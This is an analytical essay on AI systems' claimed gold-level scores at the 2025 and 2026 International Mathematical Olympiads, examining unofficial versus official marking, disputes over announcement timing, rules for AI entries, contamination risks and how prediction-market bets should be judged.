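OpenAI's markers had no access to the IMO's confidential marking schemes, which coordinators use to settle such questions. Thang Luong, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote his own company's announcement, objected mainly on this ground. Jackson (2025) reports in *OpenAI Model Wins Gold at International Mathematical Olympiad* that Luong argued nobody could verify OpenAI's claim to gold because its markers had not followed the IMO's official guidelines. Jackson attributes the same objection to Mikhail Samin, whom she mistakenly calls OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

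Luong worked for a direct competitor of OpenAI, and his objection favoured his own company, which had official marking when OpenAI did not. But he was right that former medallists can't know what that year's coordinators decided to penalise.

Using three markers makes it less likely that a real error in a proof goes unnoticed. If each marker independently has an 80% chance of noticing the error, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time. Using three markers does much less to prevent lenient marking. If all three think a gap is too small to matter, but the coordinators have decided to deduct a point for it, the markers will agree on the wrong score.

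OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome. Wei did not say whether the three markers worked for the company, which employs many past contestants. The company also did not publish the markers' first marks, which would have shown how close the decisions were.

Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who had vouched for AlphaProof's use of Lean in 2024, accused the companies of setting and marking their own homework. The IMO set the problems, but OpenAI decided how its model would take the exam, and nobody outside the company supervised it. An outside marker would have addressed Buzzard's complaint about the marking, but not OpenAI's control over the exam conditions.

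Jackson adds a reason to be cautious about OpenAI in particular. In December 2024 the company claimed that its o3 model could solve over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. The following April, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, measured about 10%. The gap is a better reason to ask which version of a model a company tested, and with how much computing, than to doubt its marking. FrontierMath problems have definite answers that a computer can check, so lenient markers can't explain the difference.

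### The case for accepting it

The best reason to accept OpenAI's score is that anyone could read the proofs. If one had contained a serious error, a single reader could have embarrassed the company by pointing it out, and its competitors had a strong incentive to look for one. Jackson writes that outsiders would struggle to verify the result until OpenAI released the model. They couldn't verify the test conditions, because nobody else could rerun the test, but they could check the proofs without the model.

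The confidential marking schemes matter less for complete solutions than for partial ones. Without a scheme, it is almost impossible to tell whether a good idea with no proof is worth one point or three. A complete and correct proof is worth 7 under any scheme, and OpenAI claimed five of those and had no partial solutions. The only remaining doubt is whether a coordinator would have found a small gap and deducted a point.

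Christiano had decided before the 2025 exam that he didn't care about this last doubt. His rule of accepting a company's defensible marks, without quibbling over 6 or 7 points, greatly reduces the risk to a claim of gold. If 5% of complete-looking proofs would lose a point but only 0.5% have a serious hole, the chance that all five pass rises from 77% to

0.995⁵ ≈ 98%.

His rule suits a bet about what AI can do, since a system that writes four perfect proofs and a fifth with an unexplained step has practically the same ability as one that explains the step. The rule is harder to defend as a definition of gold, because students who scored 34 in 2025 got silver, no matter how small the gap that lost them the point. Traders whose contracts required a gold-medal score without specifying who awarded it had to choose between these standards themselves.

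### What readers made of OpenAI's proofs

Independent readers checked some of the published proofs. In one online discussion, a reader who had solved problem 1 looked at both companies' answers to problems 1, 4 and 5 and thought they would most likely all get 7. The reader complained that long stretches of OpenAI's proof for problem 4 made no progress, but believed it contained a valid argument. A second reader who had looked at some of the proofs also thought they were complete, though OpenAI's language was strange.

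Neither of the two forum volunteers claimed to have marked all five of OpenAI's proofs. The first hadn't gone through problem 3, probably the hardest of the five, and disliked reading the geometry in problem 2. Their verdict is therefore good evidence for three of the proofs but weaker evidence for the total score of 35. They also worked without the IMO's marking schemes.

The two readers disagreed about how messy one step of problem 1 was, the same step as in the example above. OpenAI's model took the route most people would, reducing the problem to the small triangle and then ruling out *k* = 2. Google's took a less intuitive route through a more general result, from which the impossibility followed almost immediately. One reader called this part of the usual route "a mess". The other thought that drawing the diagrams was pretty much enough, and that even writing out the cases wasn't too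 painful. Both accepted OpenAI's argument and neither said the proof left anything out, but they differed on how much of it needed to be written down.

Some of the proofs were harder to judge because of how they were written. Colin Fraser, who commented on them online, thought one of Google's was good but found OpenAI's proof of the same problem impenetrable. This doesn't show that OpenAI's markers were wrong, but fewer people could check their work than publication suggests, because readers can't certify a proof they can't follow.

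On this evidence, OpenAI's model very probably solved five problems. Whether IMO coordinators would have given it 35 points or 34 is a little less certain.

### What official marking covered

Dolinar's statement about Google DeepMind addressed the quality of its finished proofs as well as its score. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reports that he called the solutions "astonishing in many respects" and said that IMO graders had found them clear, precise and mostly easy to follow.

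Dolinar's caveat that the IMO could not validate the methods still applied, and Popular Science extends it to both companies. When a journalist from The Sizzle asked about the dispute over OpenAI, the Australian Maths Trust, which hosted the 2025 contest, referred them to Dolinar's statement. Official marking therefore gave Google DeepMind's score more support than OpenAI's, but it did not support the company's account of how its model had produced the proofs.

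Some of the contest's graders doubted that the marking of AI solutions was official. One grader, who also set problems, wrote in *IMO 2025* that any claim that AI solutions were "officially graded" was a misrepresentation at best. The grader distinguished between asking a couple of individual coordinators to verify a proof and sending it through channels endorsed by everyone responsible for the marking, including the leaders of problem-setting and coordination.

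The grader was referring to the dinner after the closing ceremony, where employees of an AI company approached graders with laptops and asked them to mark their model's solutions on the spot. Another coordinator described the same scene and assumed that the companies wanted to publish quickly. This coordinator objected that it was nothing like real coordination, which involves marking schemes and discussions. Graders at the dinner had no such discussions and perhaps only their memory of the marking scheme.

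Neither coordinator named the company with the laptops, and their accounts don't show how Google DeepMind's proofs reached the people who marked them. The grader did say that the company with the laptops was not the one that had announced its result within an hour of the ceremony.

The second coordinator also complained that no formal agreements, regulations or parameters governed how AI systems took part, and that nobody had explained what "official IMO certification" involved. One worry was that a company could keep a poor score quiet, whereas the IMO publishes every student's marks, including zeros. Tao's list had included this kind of silent withdrawal, which even perfect marking can't prevent.

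The facts behind "officially graded" and "misrepresentations at best" may be compatible, though the phrases are hard to reconcile. The IMO's president publicly confirmed a score, which is official in an ordinary sense, but the coordinators who gave it may have worked outside the full process used for students' scripts. ByteDance's result suggests that the marking was fairly careful in at least one case. The IMO certified 2 points for the company's unfinished solution to problem 1, and it is hard to see how anyone could arrive at that score without the marking scheme.

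The grader's criticism weakens the claim that the five proofs behind Google DeepMind's 35 points were treated exactly as a student's would be, but it is no reason to think that any of them was wrong.

### What the IMO offered companies

OpenAI might also have been able to get official marking. Its researcher Noam Brown said the IMO had emailed the company about two months before his post to invite it to a formal version of the contest, in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language. Brown added that the IMO never approached the company about a natural-language option.

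The IMO arranged marking for Google DeepMind's proofs, which were written in prose. Samin reported that companies working with the IMO to assess their models met its representatives in person on 16 July, the day of the second exam paper. He quoted someone involved who expected that OpenAI could have joined if it had contacted the IMO beforehand and expressed interest.

These accounts are compatible. Brown was describing what the IMO offered, and Samin's source was guessing what it would have agreed to if asked. An anonymous source's guess about something that never happened can't establish that OpenAI turned down official marking. But OpenAI knew from the email that the IMO was interested in AI entries, and it could easily have replied to ask about prose proofs.

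The invitation also explains some of the confusion over what was official. A contest in Lean would have needed few human markers, but by July the strongest entries were in prose. The IMO needed experienced people to read them at the end of a contest with 630 students. Companies that had not arranged marking in advance could still try to find a willing coordinator at dinner.

### Two perfect scores in 2026

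Xiaohongshu (RedNote) claimed a perfect score for dots-note-3.0 on the July 2026 IMO, held in Shanghai, and Huawei claimed the same for Celia. Only seven of the 666 students got full marks, according to an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

The evidence of official marking is more direct for Huawei. *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), published on 21 July by the news portal 中华网, quoted Dolinar congratulating the company and confirming that its solutions "have achieved a perfect score of 42 points". The article reads like publicity and ends with a disclaimer that readers should not base trades on it. The quotation is probably genuine, though, because a company of Huawei's size would be foolish to risk inventing one from the IMO's president. In it, as in his 2025 statement, Dolinar vouches for the solutions but does not say how the system produced them.

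Xiaohongshu said it had submitted its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading, and that no large language model had previously achieved a perfect score "under the IMO's official judging process". Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026), an Arabic newspaper report, also attributes its account of the marking to the company. Other outlets left out the attribution. The Nepali news site Onlinekhabar's *चिनियाँ एआई मोडलले बनायो नयाँ रेकर्ड, गणित ओलम्पियाडमा शतप्रतिशत अंक* (2026) called dots-note-3.0 the second AI model with an official gold-level result, after Google's in 2025. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 went further, reporting an "official" perfect-score gold medal in the headline of *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026).

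No AI system won a medal at the IMO itself, which only national teams can enter. The "special invitation" in Huawei's publicity must therefore have been to a separate assessment. Asharq Al-Awsat makes this clear, and adds that the systems can't have beaten every human, because seven students matched their score.

Both companies also claimed to be first. Chen credited RedNote, while the technology writer 钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, credited Huawei. The companies' own claims do not directly conflict, because RedNote claimed to have the first large language model, while Huawei claimed in its publicity to have the first agent, meaning a system that plans its own steps and uses tools.

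### The rules for AI entries in 2026

By 2026 the companies could at least point to some rules. According to The Standard, the companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam and had to submit their solutions within a time limit, which the report doesn't specify. Xiaohongshu said the rules strictly prohibited human intervention. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, this ruled out giving the system hints, editing its answers and choosing among several solutions it had produced. Onlinekhabar attributes the ban to the organisers.

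These rules covered two of the ways Tao had listed a year earlier to make a contestant's results look better, hints and selection by a person, but apparently left others open. A system could presumably still write a thousand proofs and choose the best one itself. Asharq Al-Awsat points out that neither company published enough for outsiders to compare the size of the systems, the computing they used or the number of attempts. Neither The Standard nor Asharq Al-Awsat describes anybody supervising the runs, so the ban on human help may have rested on the companies' word, as in 2025.

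The rules may also have allowed tools. 钟 describes Huawei's entry as an agent built for the contest that could turn problems into a formal representation and use software for algebra and geometric drawing. OpenAI had said that its 2025 model used no tools. If 钟's description is accurate, the scores of 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026 came from quite different tests, even apart from the change of problems.

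Onlinekhabar reports that Xiaohongshu told China Daily the version it had entered was still internal but would soon be open-source. Outsiders could then see how often the system repeats its success and how much computing it needs, although the problems and solutions would be public by that time.

Another olympiad has fuller rules for AI models. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), a contest for school students, created a separate track for them in 2026. IOAI's *Rules & Format* covers entry requirements, procedures, evaluation, ranking and how the organisers will publish the results. The organisers could update the rules before the event but promised not to change the format substantially. A public document like this would have addressed most of the coordinators' complaints from 2025, and outsiders wouldn't have to piece the rules together from company statements.

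### How much the marking matters for a perfect score

The gold cut-off in 2026 was 29 points, so a system with 42 had 13 to spare. Coordinators could have rejected one of its six proofs completely, leaving 35 points, and it would still have reached gold. The claim to perfection is much more fragile. With a 5% chance of losing a point on each proof, a perfect score survives with probability

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74,

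slightly less than the figure for gold in 2025. Official marking therefore matters a lot for deciding whether Huawei and Xiaohongshu really got full marks, and very little for deciding whether they reached gold.

The same goes for Deedy Das's test of four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. His AI markers were a much weaker check than three former medallists, let alone IMO coordinators. But a system's true score would fall below gold only if they had missed 14 points' worth of mistakes in its proofs.

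## The timing of the 2025 announcements

OpenAI published its claim to 35 points on 19 July 2025, more than two days before the IMO's president publicly confirmed any AI's score. Several people at the contest accused the company of taking attention away from the students. OpenAI replied that it had waited as long as anyone had asked it to. Much of the dispute was about a two-hour period on Saturday evening in Queensland, around midnight in San Francisco.

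### From the second paper to Harmonic's broadcast

The students sat their second paper on Wednesday 16 July, according to the Australian Maths Trust's *International Mathematical Olympiad 2025*. Mikhail Samin reported that the IMO met the cooperating AI companies the same day and that they agreed to announce nothing before 28 July. Leaders and coordinators spent the next two days settling the students' marks, and the Jury was due to decide the medals on Friday night.

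The IMO had a public live scoreboard, but had to take it down. Joseph Myers wrote in Jiang's *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (2025), a thread on the Lean forum, that AI companies' web scrapers had apparently overloaded the system that coordinators used to enter marks. Results were circulating by Saturday morning anyway. Junyan Xu linked to a screenshot of a Chinese chat in which people congratulated the Chinese team, and somebody asked whether DeepMind had gold too and was told yes.

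The long number in the web address of a post on X (formerly Twitter) encodes when the post appeared. Dividing the number by 2²² and adding 1,288,834,974,657 gives the time in milliseconds since the start of 1970. This calculation puts Alexander Wei's announcement of OpenAI's result at 07:50 UTC on 19 July. Jiang linked to it within about an hour.

| Event | Sunshine Coast | UTC | San Francisco |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
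| Chat screenshot appears on X | Sat 19 July, 08:25 | Fri 18 July, 22:25 | Fri 18 July, 15:25 |
| Closing ceremony due to start | Sat 19 July, 16:00 | Sat 19 July, 06:00 | Fri 18 July, 23:00 |
| OpenAI's announcement | Sat 19 July, 17:50 | Sat 19 July, 07:50 | Sat 19 July, 00:50 |
| Closing party due to start | Sat 19 July, 18:00 | Sat 19 July, 08:00 | Sat 19 July, 01:00 |
| Myers reports the reaction at the party | Sat 19 July, 21:24 | Sat 19 July, 11:24 | Sat 19 July, 04:24 |
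| Forum users note Google DeepMind's announcement | Tue 22 July, 02:51 | Mon 21 July, 16:51 | Mon 21 July, 09:51 |
| Harmonic's broadcast is under way | Tue 29 July, 08:21 | Mon 28 July, 22:21 | Mon 28 July, 15:21 |

The times for the ceremony and the party are only planned times from the programme of the *2025 International Mathematical Olympiad Alumni Reunion*, which is marked as approximate and lists 20 July as a Monday (it was a Sunday). The time for Google DeepMind's announcement is when Andy Jiang wrote in Asher's *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (2025), another forum thread, that the company had just made it.

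Harmonic said publicly that the IMO Board had asked it and the other participating companies to wait until 28 July, and it waited. ByteDance had gone public by then, since Myers mentioned in Meiburg's thread on the broadcast that he had already questioned the company.

### Four accounts

Samin, Myers, OpenAI's Noam Brown and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis gave different versions of what the IMO had wanted and what OpenAI had done.

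| | When OpenAI posted | What the IMO wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samin | Before the closing ceremony | A wait of a week after the ceremony |
| Myers | Before the closing party | Coordinators generally favoured a wait of at least a week |
| Brown | After the ceremony, at about 6 p.m. local time | A wait until the ceremony had ended |
| Hassabis | Did not say | A wait until experts had verified the results and the students had had their acclaim |

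Samin was almost certainly wrong about the ceremony. Wei posted an hour and 50 minutes after it was due to start. *IMO 2025*, written by a grader, places an AI company's announcement, evidently OpenAI's, within an hour of the students receiving their medals. The timestamp alone can't prove Brown's claim that the last speech was over. But Myers, who was at the party and disapproved of OpenAI's conduct, complained only that the post came before the party.

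Samin probably got a garbled version of Myers's message. According to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (2025), a coordinator told Samin that it was "rude and inappropriate" of OpenAI to post before the ceremony. Myers had used the same words on the Lean forum, and by the next day people on Twitter had picked up the forum's discussion, as Eric Wieser noted in Asher's thread.

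Myers had talked at the party to Ria van Huffel, the IMO's secretary general, who was happy for him to report the general sense of the Jury and coordinators. He had not been able to ask the president, Gregor Dolinar, and said he could not speak for the Board. The grader's post shows that Myers wasn't alone in disapproving, but the claim that most of the Jury and coordinators agreed rests on his account of his conversation with van Huffel. Myers never wrote that OpenAI had broken an instruction.

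Brown is the only source for his account of the request. He first said that he had told "one organizer" about the announcement beforehand, and that this man had asked him to wait until the ceremony ended. In a later version, which Willison quoted in his post on Luong and Lockhart's announcement, Brown described the organizer as an IMO board member and added that nobody had ever asked for a later date. He named no one in either version. It is a little odd that a board member didn't mention 28 July if the Board had just asked other companies to wait until then. Perhaps the board member thought the date applied only to companies that had joined the official process, or was busy and answered quickly.

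Samin claimed that the organizers had directly asked OpenAI not to announce straight after the contest. But his own source on the 16 July meeting supposed that OpenAI had stayed out and so hadn't known the ground rules the others had agreed, which is much closer to Brown's version.

The 28 July date itself is well supported. Samin's source and Harmonic both gave it, and Harmonic kept to it even though this meant announcing a week after Google. The date also fits the coordinators' view, since a week after the ceremony was Saturday 26 July and the 28th was the following Monday.

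Google DeepMind also announced its results before the agreed date. Creative Collaboration reported that the company had prepared to announce on that date but moved the announcement forward because of OpenAI. Hassabis said that Google had held back on Friday at the Board's request and now had permission to publish. He is the source for the permission, but Dolinar is unlikely to have supplied a statement confirming Google's score for an announcement he opposed. Willison initially repeated a rumour that the Gemini team was just waiting for Google's press office, but withdrew it after Hassabis's explanation.

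### Courtesy to the students

The complaint about courtesy doesn't depend on whether OpenAI broke a promise. The grader in *IMO 2025* thought students who had worked so hard deserved the limelight to themselves for much longer than an hour. Instead, competing companies rushed out their results, and journalists wrote about AI when they might have written about the students. Kevin Buzzard called OpenAI's haste "quite distasteful" when everyone else was waiting. Out of respect for the contestants, Jason Rute and Justin Asher proposed that the Lean forum stop discussing the result until the other companies had announced theirs.

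OpenAI had apparently done what one official asked, and Wei congratulated the contestants in his announcement. That is a fair defence against the charge of defying the IMO but a weaker one against the charge of rudeness, because a company that cared about the students' weekend could have asked a few more people or waited until Monday.

The IMO's public statement is weaker evidence of official anger than some readers thought, because the organizers apparently wrote it for Saturday morning, hours before OpenAI posted. The host's closing-day statement, which Xu quoted in Jiang's thread, contains the same warning from Dolinar that the IMO could not validate the methods. In it, the organizers promised an update on the AIMO prize "later this morning", welcomed the private tests of AI models and expected the results to be of great interest. Dolinar was presumably addressing the companies the IMO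 had invited. The Sizzle presented him as casting doubt on OpenAI's claims, and took his wish that the students "enjoy your day in the spotlight" as a hint about the row.

### Evidence about the proofs

OpenAI's five proofs would have been just as correct if the company had published them on 28 July instead of 19 July. A reader who thinks the timing was bad behaviour has no reason to deduct a point for it.

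The grading and the timing of OpenAI's announcement are easy to confuse because OpenAI stayed outside the official process, which left it with neither a coordinator's mark nor an agreed date. A trader who has already lowered her estimate because former medallists marked the proofs shouldn't lower it again because the timing upset people.

The early date affected how well outsiders could check the claim in its first few days. On 28 June, about two and a half weeks before the exam, Myers had warned in Jiang's thread that companies might rush to announce while many people qualified to comment were busy at the contest or travelling home from Australia. Buzzard was nervous too, partly because people might have "lots of money riding on my opinion" about whether an AI had met the Grand Challenge.

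Some prediction markets had put the chance of an AI gold at around 18%, according to Creative Collaboration, and prices moved on OpenAI's announcement, before any AI's official mark was public. Google's announcement came 57 hours later, with Dolinar's confirmation of Google's score only. OpenAI's post was a useful clue that AI systems had become good enough to win gold, but it couldn't settle a contract that required official marking.

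### What a delay means for a bet

Contest organizers want companies to wait, but somebody judging a bet may want the evidence quickly, because once the problems are public, developers can adjust a system, run it again and report the better result. OpenAI announced about three days after the second exam paper, Google DeepMind five and a half days after it, and Harmonic nearly thirteen. A judge who trusted only prompt announcements would be most suspicious of Harmonic, the company that did what the IMO had asked. Paul Christiano's terms for his wager gave weight to whether a result came within a week, but a company that waited until the IMO's requested date could not announce that soon.

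The conflict largely disappears if a company submits its attempt immediately and announces it later. The IMO's official process in 2025 worked this way. The organizers wanted AI submissions by 18 July, ten days before the companies were supposed to publish. ByteDance's system completed the fifth proof it needed for gold only after the submission deadline.

A company outside the official process could protect itself by posting a hash, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. Changing even one letter of the file changes the hash, and finding another file with the same hash is practically impossible. OpenAI could have posted a 64-character hash of its proofs on 17 July without distracting anybody from the students. After it released the proofs, readers could have computed the hash themselves to confirm that the text hadn't changed.

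A hash can't show that an AI wrote the proofs, or that nobody adjusted the system in the day or two before the company posted the hash. A company could also post a hundred hashes and later reveal only the file with the best score. The terms of a bet would therefore have to allow only one submission per system, and ideally require the company to publish that submission whatever its score.

A bet on whether an AI wins olympiad gold needs one deadline for submitting the proofs and a later one for publishing them. For example, its terms could require a company to submit its proofs within 48 hours of the second exam paper and publish them within two months. Manifold's rival market had only the publication deadline, which gave companies time to respect the IMO's wishes but also to change their systems.

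Waiting hurts traders who are still betting when others already know the result. The Chinese chat screenshot appeared more than nine hours before OpenAI's announcement, and anyone who believed it could have bet on an AI gold before most traders had heard anything. In 2024, a prematurely published article about Google DeepMind's silver-level score coincided with a 20-point jump on the wager's market. Such leaks become more likely as the embargo gets longer and more people know the score. Market operators could suspend trading between the exam and the announcements, but this would remove the forecasts people most want to see.

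### Timing in 2024 and 2026

Google DeepMind had dealt with the same question in 2024. Oliver Nash, who was involved that year and has since left the company, wrote in Jiang's thread that the team had committed not to share anything until the competition finished, because it was a children's event. In its announcement, Google DeepMind thanked Dolinar and Geoff Smith of the IMO Board, so it had evidently been in contact with them.

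In 2026 the companies again had a deadline for submitting their answers. The closing ceremony took place in Shanghai on 20 July (任, 2026, *2026年第67届国际数学奥林匹克（IMO2026）闭幕式举行*). A Chinese news portal carried Huawei's publicity the next day, and The Straits Times dated the company's statement to 22 July. Either date is well short of the one-week wait that coordinators had wanted in 2025. But Huawei's publicity included congratulations from Dolinar, which suggests that the IMO didn't object.

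The students had the ceremony to themselves, since neither 任's report nor the closing notice from the IMO (2026) mentions AI. For a bet on the 2026 contest, the submission deadline would have been a better test of late changes than the date of either company's announcement. How much better depends on how long the companies had, because a five-hour limit would rule out far more tinkering than a five-day one.

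## Which contest and which version of a system count

A deadline for submitting proofs limits how long developers can tinker with a system after the exam. A bet can also require the system to exist before the exam, so that nobody can consult the problems while building it. Bettors disagreed about whether this was necessary. A model finished in October may have been built without using July's problems, and people who wanted to know what it could do saw little reason to wait for the following July.

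### How a system can get to know the problems

The concern is contamination, meaning that the problems or their solutions influenced a system before its test. *MathArena* (2025), a paper about a project that tests language models on new mathematics competitions, describes two ways this can happen. Developers may train a model on text that includes the problems. They may also try several models or settings on the problems and keep whichever does best, which inflates the score even if the chosen model was never trained on a solution. The project found strong signs of contamination on the 2024 AIME, an American competition with numerical answers.

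Someone who has read a solution can also put part of it into the instructions, which contaminates the test even if the model never trained on that solution.

Practising on older problems is generally considered fair. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, an online discussion of a private wager, one participant estimated the chance of gold for an AI that hadn't trained on any earlier contest questions. Another called that condition ridiculous, and a third pointed out that contestants work through practically all past IMO problems.

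Requiring developers to finish the system before the exam prevents all of this, provided that the "system" includes its instructions. But outsiders need a way to know that it was finished. A trader on Manifold explained that this was why the IMO Grand Challenge wanted developers to release their systems before the first day. Yudkowsky had dismissed this condition, but it had a sensible purpose.

### o3-mini and the 2024 problems

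In early 2025, AdamK suggested that somebody run OpenAI's o3-mini on the 2024 paper, which was then about half a year old. He argued that the result should count because Christiano's forecast covered any contest from 2022 to 2025. He also took the "end of 2025" wording as a sign that the two men would accept a newer model's score on the latest paper, as long as the model had never seen it. He told other traders on Manifold that the forecasting site Metaculus took the same approach to gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students.

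Eric Neyman objected that the market required an AI built before the contest, so o3-mini was too late for the 2024 exam, however well it did. It could still win the bet for Yudkowsky, but only on the 2025 exam.

A third trader was more concerned about contamination. An AI trained after a contest could have both the questions and the answers in its training data, and current models can easily reproduce answers they were trained on. This trader thought the only way to be sure was to use an AI trained before the problems became public.

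AdamK wanted OpenAI to confirm that the model had never seen the problems, but OpenAI would have found that difficult to confirm. Solutions to the 2024 problems had been online for months, in many languages and in discussions that don't mention the IMO by name, and a company that searches its training data for the official wording can easily miss a paraphrase.

Christiano sided with Neyman. He ruled that he would now judge only by the 2025 contest, which ended the argument about o3-mini, and explained that his criterion had mirrored the Grand Challenge. AdamK had already accepted that the market shouldn't resolve yet if people read the "before the IMO" clauses strictly. The ruling left Yudkowsky's side with only the 2025 contest and didn't settle what exactly had to exist before it.

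### Christiano's test for a finished system

Christiano answered that in his July 2025 comment on Manifold. He would concede on a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July, the day of the first paper, had solved enough of the 2025 problems for gold. "Built" meant that:

- somebody had written the software;
- the computing cluster physically existed;
- somebody had selected the software and parameters for an attempt, if the company decided to make one.

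The developers were not supposed to adjust the system after seeing the problems. A company could not define a hundred systems and report whichever one got gold, or make a hundred full attempts and report the best. But it could let the system choose between approaches by any automated rule.

The condition on selecting software and parameters matters most in practice. Suppose a company has a general model and a separate geometry program, and an engineer reads the exam, sees that problem 2 is geometry, and sends it to the geometry program. All the software and hardware existed before the exam, but a person has done a little of the work. If the system recognises geometry problems and sends them to the geometry program by itself, that is allowed. Likewise, AlphaProof would presumably have been allowed to retrain itself on variants of a contest problem, since its developers had settled the procedure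 beforehand, but it failed to meet the time condition.

Traders had disagreed about how easily an AI could qualify under a looser rule. One, commenting on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, thought a company could try many versions of something like AlphaProof until one qualified by chance. Another commenter replied that a company can run many versions at once anyway, so a looser rule would add only two ways to cheat: people could choose tweaks to suit the problems, and time spent on earlier versions wouldn't count toward the time limit.

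The second of these could be worth a great deal. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of gold in one full attempt, which takes the nine hours that students get. In three days, a company could make eight attempts one after another, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83%.

The company could then truthfully say that its winning run had kept to the students' hours.

Christiano knew he might not be able to tell whether a company had done something like this, so he planned to ask its researchers. If the attempt took place less than a week after the IMO and there was no clear sign that the company had adjusted its system after a failure, he would give it the benefit of the doubt. He would be more suspicious after a longer delay, because a company that had finalized its settings before the exam had no real reason to wait.

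The one-week limit applied to the attempt, not the announcement, so a company could run its system immediately and announce the result after the IMO's embargo. The limit is rather generous, since a week is long enough for eighteen nine-hour attempts. But it makes training a new model from scratch difficult, and a judge needs some cutoff.

### What outsiders could check in 2025

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced their results so soon after the exam that their attempts must have taken place within Christiano's week. Readers can infer this from the dates without trusting either company. The dates also make it practically certain that the hardware and most of the software existed beforehand, because no company develops a new large language model and builds a data centre for it in a few days.

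Neither company published a record of its settings from before the exam or a count of its attempts, so outsiders can't confirm that the settings were fixed. An engineer can change an instruction in a minute. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Google DeepMind's disclosure that it had given its model "general hints and tips on how to approach IMO problems". A tip such as "try small cases first" is ordinary preparation if somebody wrote it in June, but it breaks Christiano's rule if somebody added it after reading the sunny-lines problem. There is no evidence that Google did this, but outsiders couldn't rule it out without a dated copy of the instructions.

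The IMO's submission deadline limits when ByteDance's system could have produced its solutions, but it doesn't show how often anybody restarted or adjusted the system. Harmonic waited until the embargo ended to announce its result, so the announcement date can't show that it made its attempt within a week.

Christiano's test was therefore well designed for a bet between two people willing to believe what researchers told them. A suspicious trader could confirm that the attempts were prompt and that the companies hadn't built their systems from scratch, but had to take the more important part on trust.

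### Gold from a public model, with two hints

A model that anyone can use avoids some of these difficulties. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, reported correct solutions to the first five problems from an ordinary Google model, using a procedure they supplied. The model was already available before the contest, so its training could not have included the problems.

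Gemini 2.5 Pro could spend at most 32,768 tokens (pieces of words) on thinking before it answered. Huang and Yang found that this wasn't enough for a typical IMO problem and that the model almost always used it all up, so they split the work into steps:

1. The model writes one or more solutions. The prompt demands rigour and tells it to report partial results instead of hiding a gap.
2. The model reviews and improves each solution, with another 32,768 tokens to think.
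3. The model works as a verifier under different instructions and lists the faults, separating critical errors from gaps in the justification.
4. The model reviews this list, to remove mistaken complaints.
5. The model corrects the solution, which goes back to the verifier.
6. The system accepts a solution once it has passed the verifier five times, and rejects it if serious faults keep turning up.

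The five checks aren't independent, because the same model does all of them, and an error it can't recognise will get through every time. If they were independent, a verifier that misses a particular error 30% of the time would have only a 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, chance of missing it five times running. Huang and Yang wrote that the verifier seldom missed critical errors in their experience, but they gave no figures.

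Their additions to the first two problems were the controversial part. After problem 1, the sunny-lines problem, they wrote "Let us try to solve the problem by induction." They told the model to try analytic geometry (working with coordinates) on problem 2.

Induction proves a claim for every whole number by showing that each case follows from the one before, and it is the natural way to reduce the sunny-lines problem to *n* = 3. The hint gave the model the right strategy, but not the answer or the fact that some line must be a side of the triangle formed by the points.

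Huang and Yang acknowledged this, but argued that induction and coordinates are very general methods, and that a system with several AI agents would assign at least one agent to each. On this view, the hints reduced computing time but didn't give the model any new ability. They concluded that Gemini could clearly reason well enough to win gold.

This is plausible as an argument about capability, since a problem that begins "let *n* ≥ 3" is an obvious candidate for induction. But it describes a system that Huang and Yang could have built, not the one that produced the results in the July paper. A multi-agent system would also have tried methods that don't work, and would then have had to identify which agent had succeeded. Huang and Yang skipped that stage on two problems by choosing the method themselves, after solutions were available online.

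The medal depends on the two problems. Without problem 1, the total falls from 35 to 28, a silver, and without problem 2 as well, it falls to 21, a bronze.

Critics also objected that the system sampled repeatedly, starting from 20 different solutions to problem 3. This complaint seems much weaker, because the verifier chose between the candidates, which Christiano's rule allows. The time limit could have been a problem, though. A trader commenting on Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* noticed that the paper didn't seem to mention one.

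Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) noted that nobody had preregistered the result (published the plan beforehand) or independently verified it. Epoch AI still thought the result fitted other evidence that existing models could get much of the way to gold with more computing power. It argued that OpenAI's and Google's experimental systems had mainly improved in reliability, since the five problems they solved were no harder than ones AI had solved before.

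### MathArena's scores

MathArena tested five public models on the same six problems without hints. It usually has two people mark each proof independently, without knowing which model wrote it, using a marking scheme that imitates the contest's. Each model gets four attempts at a problem, and its score is the average.

For the IMO, MathArena gave the models extra help in choosing which proofs to submit. According to Epoch AI, a model wrote 32 proofs for each attempt and judged them in a knockout tournament, and the winner counted as the attempt. Over four attempts, each model wrote 128 proofs for each problem.

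Marcus (2025) reported in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with an average of 13 points out of 42. None of the others (o3, o4-mini, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1) averaged more than 7. Even the best public model therefore fell 6 points short of bronze, and its score was closer to zero than to the gold threshold.

Scientific American reported that none of the five models produced a complete solution, but Epoch AI says that Gemini solved problem 3 in at least one of its four attempts. Epoch AI is probably right, because its account is more specific and Huang and Yang cite MathArena's finding that Gemini could get a rigorous solution to that problem about half the time from 32 samples.

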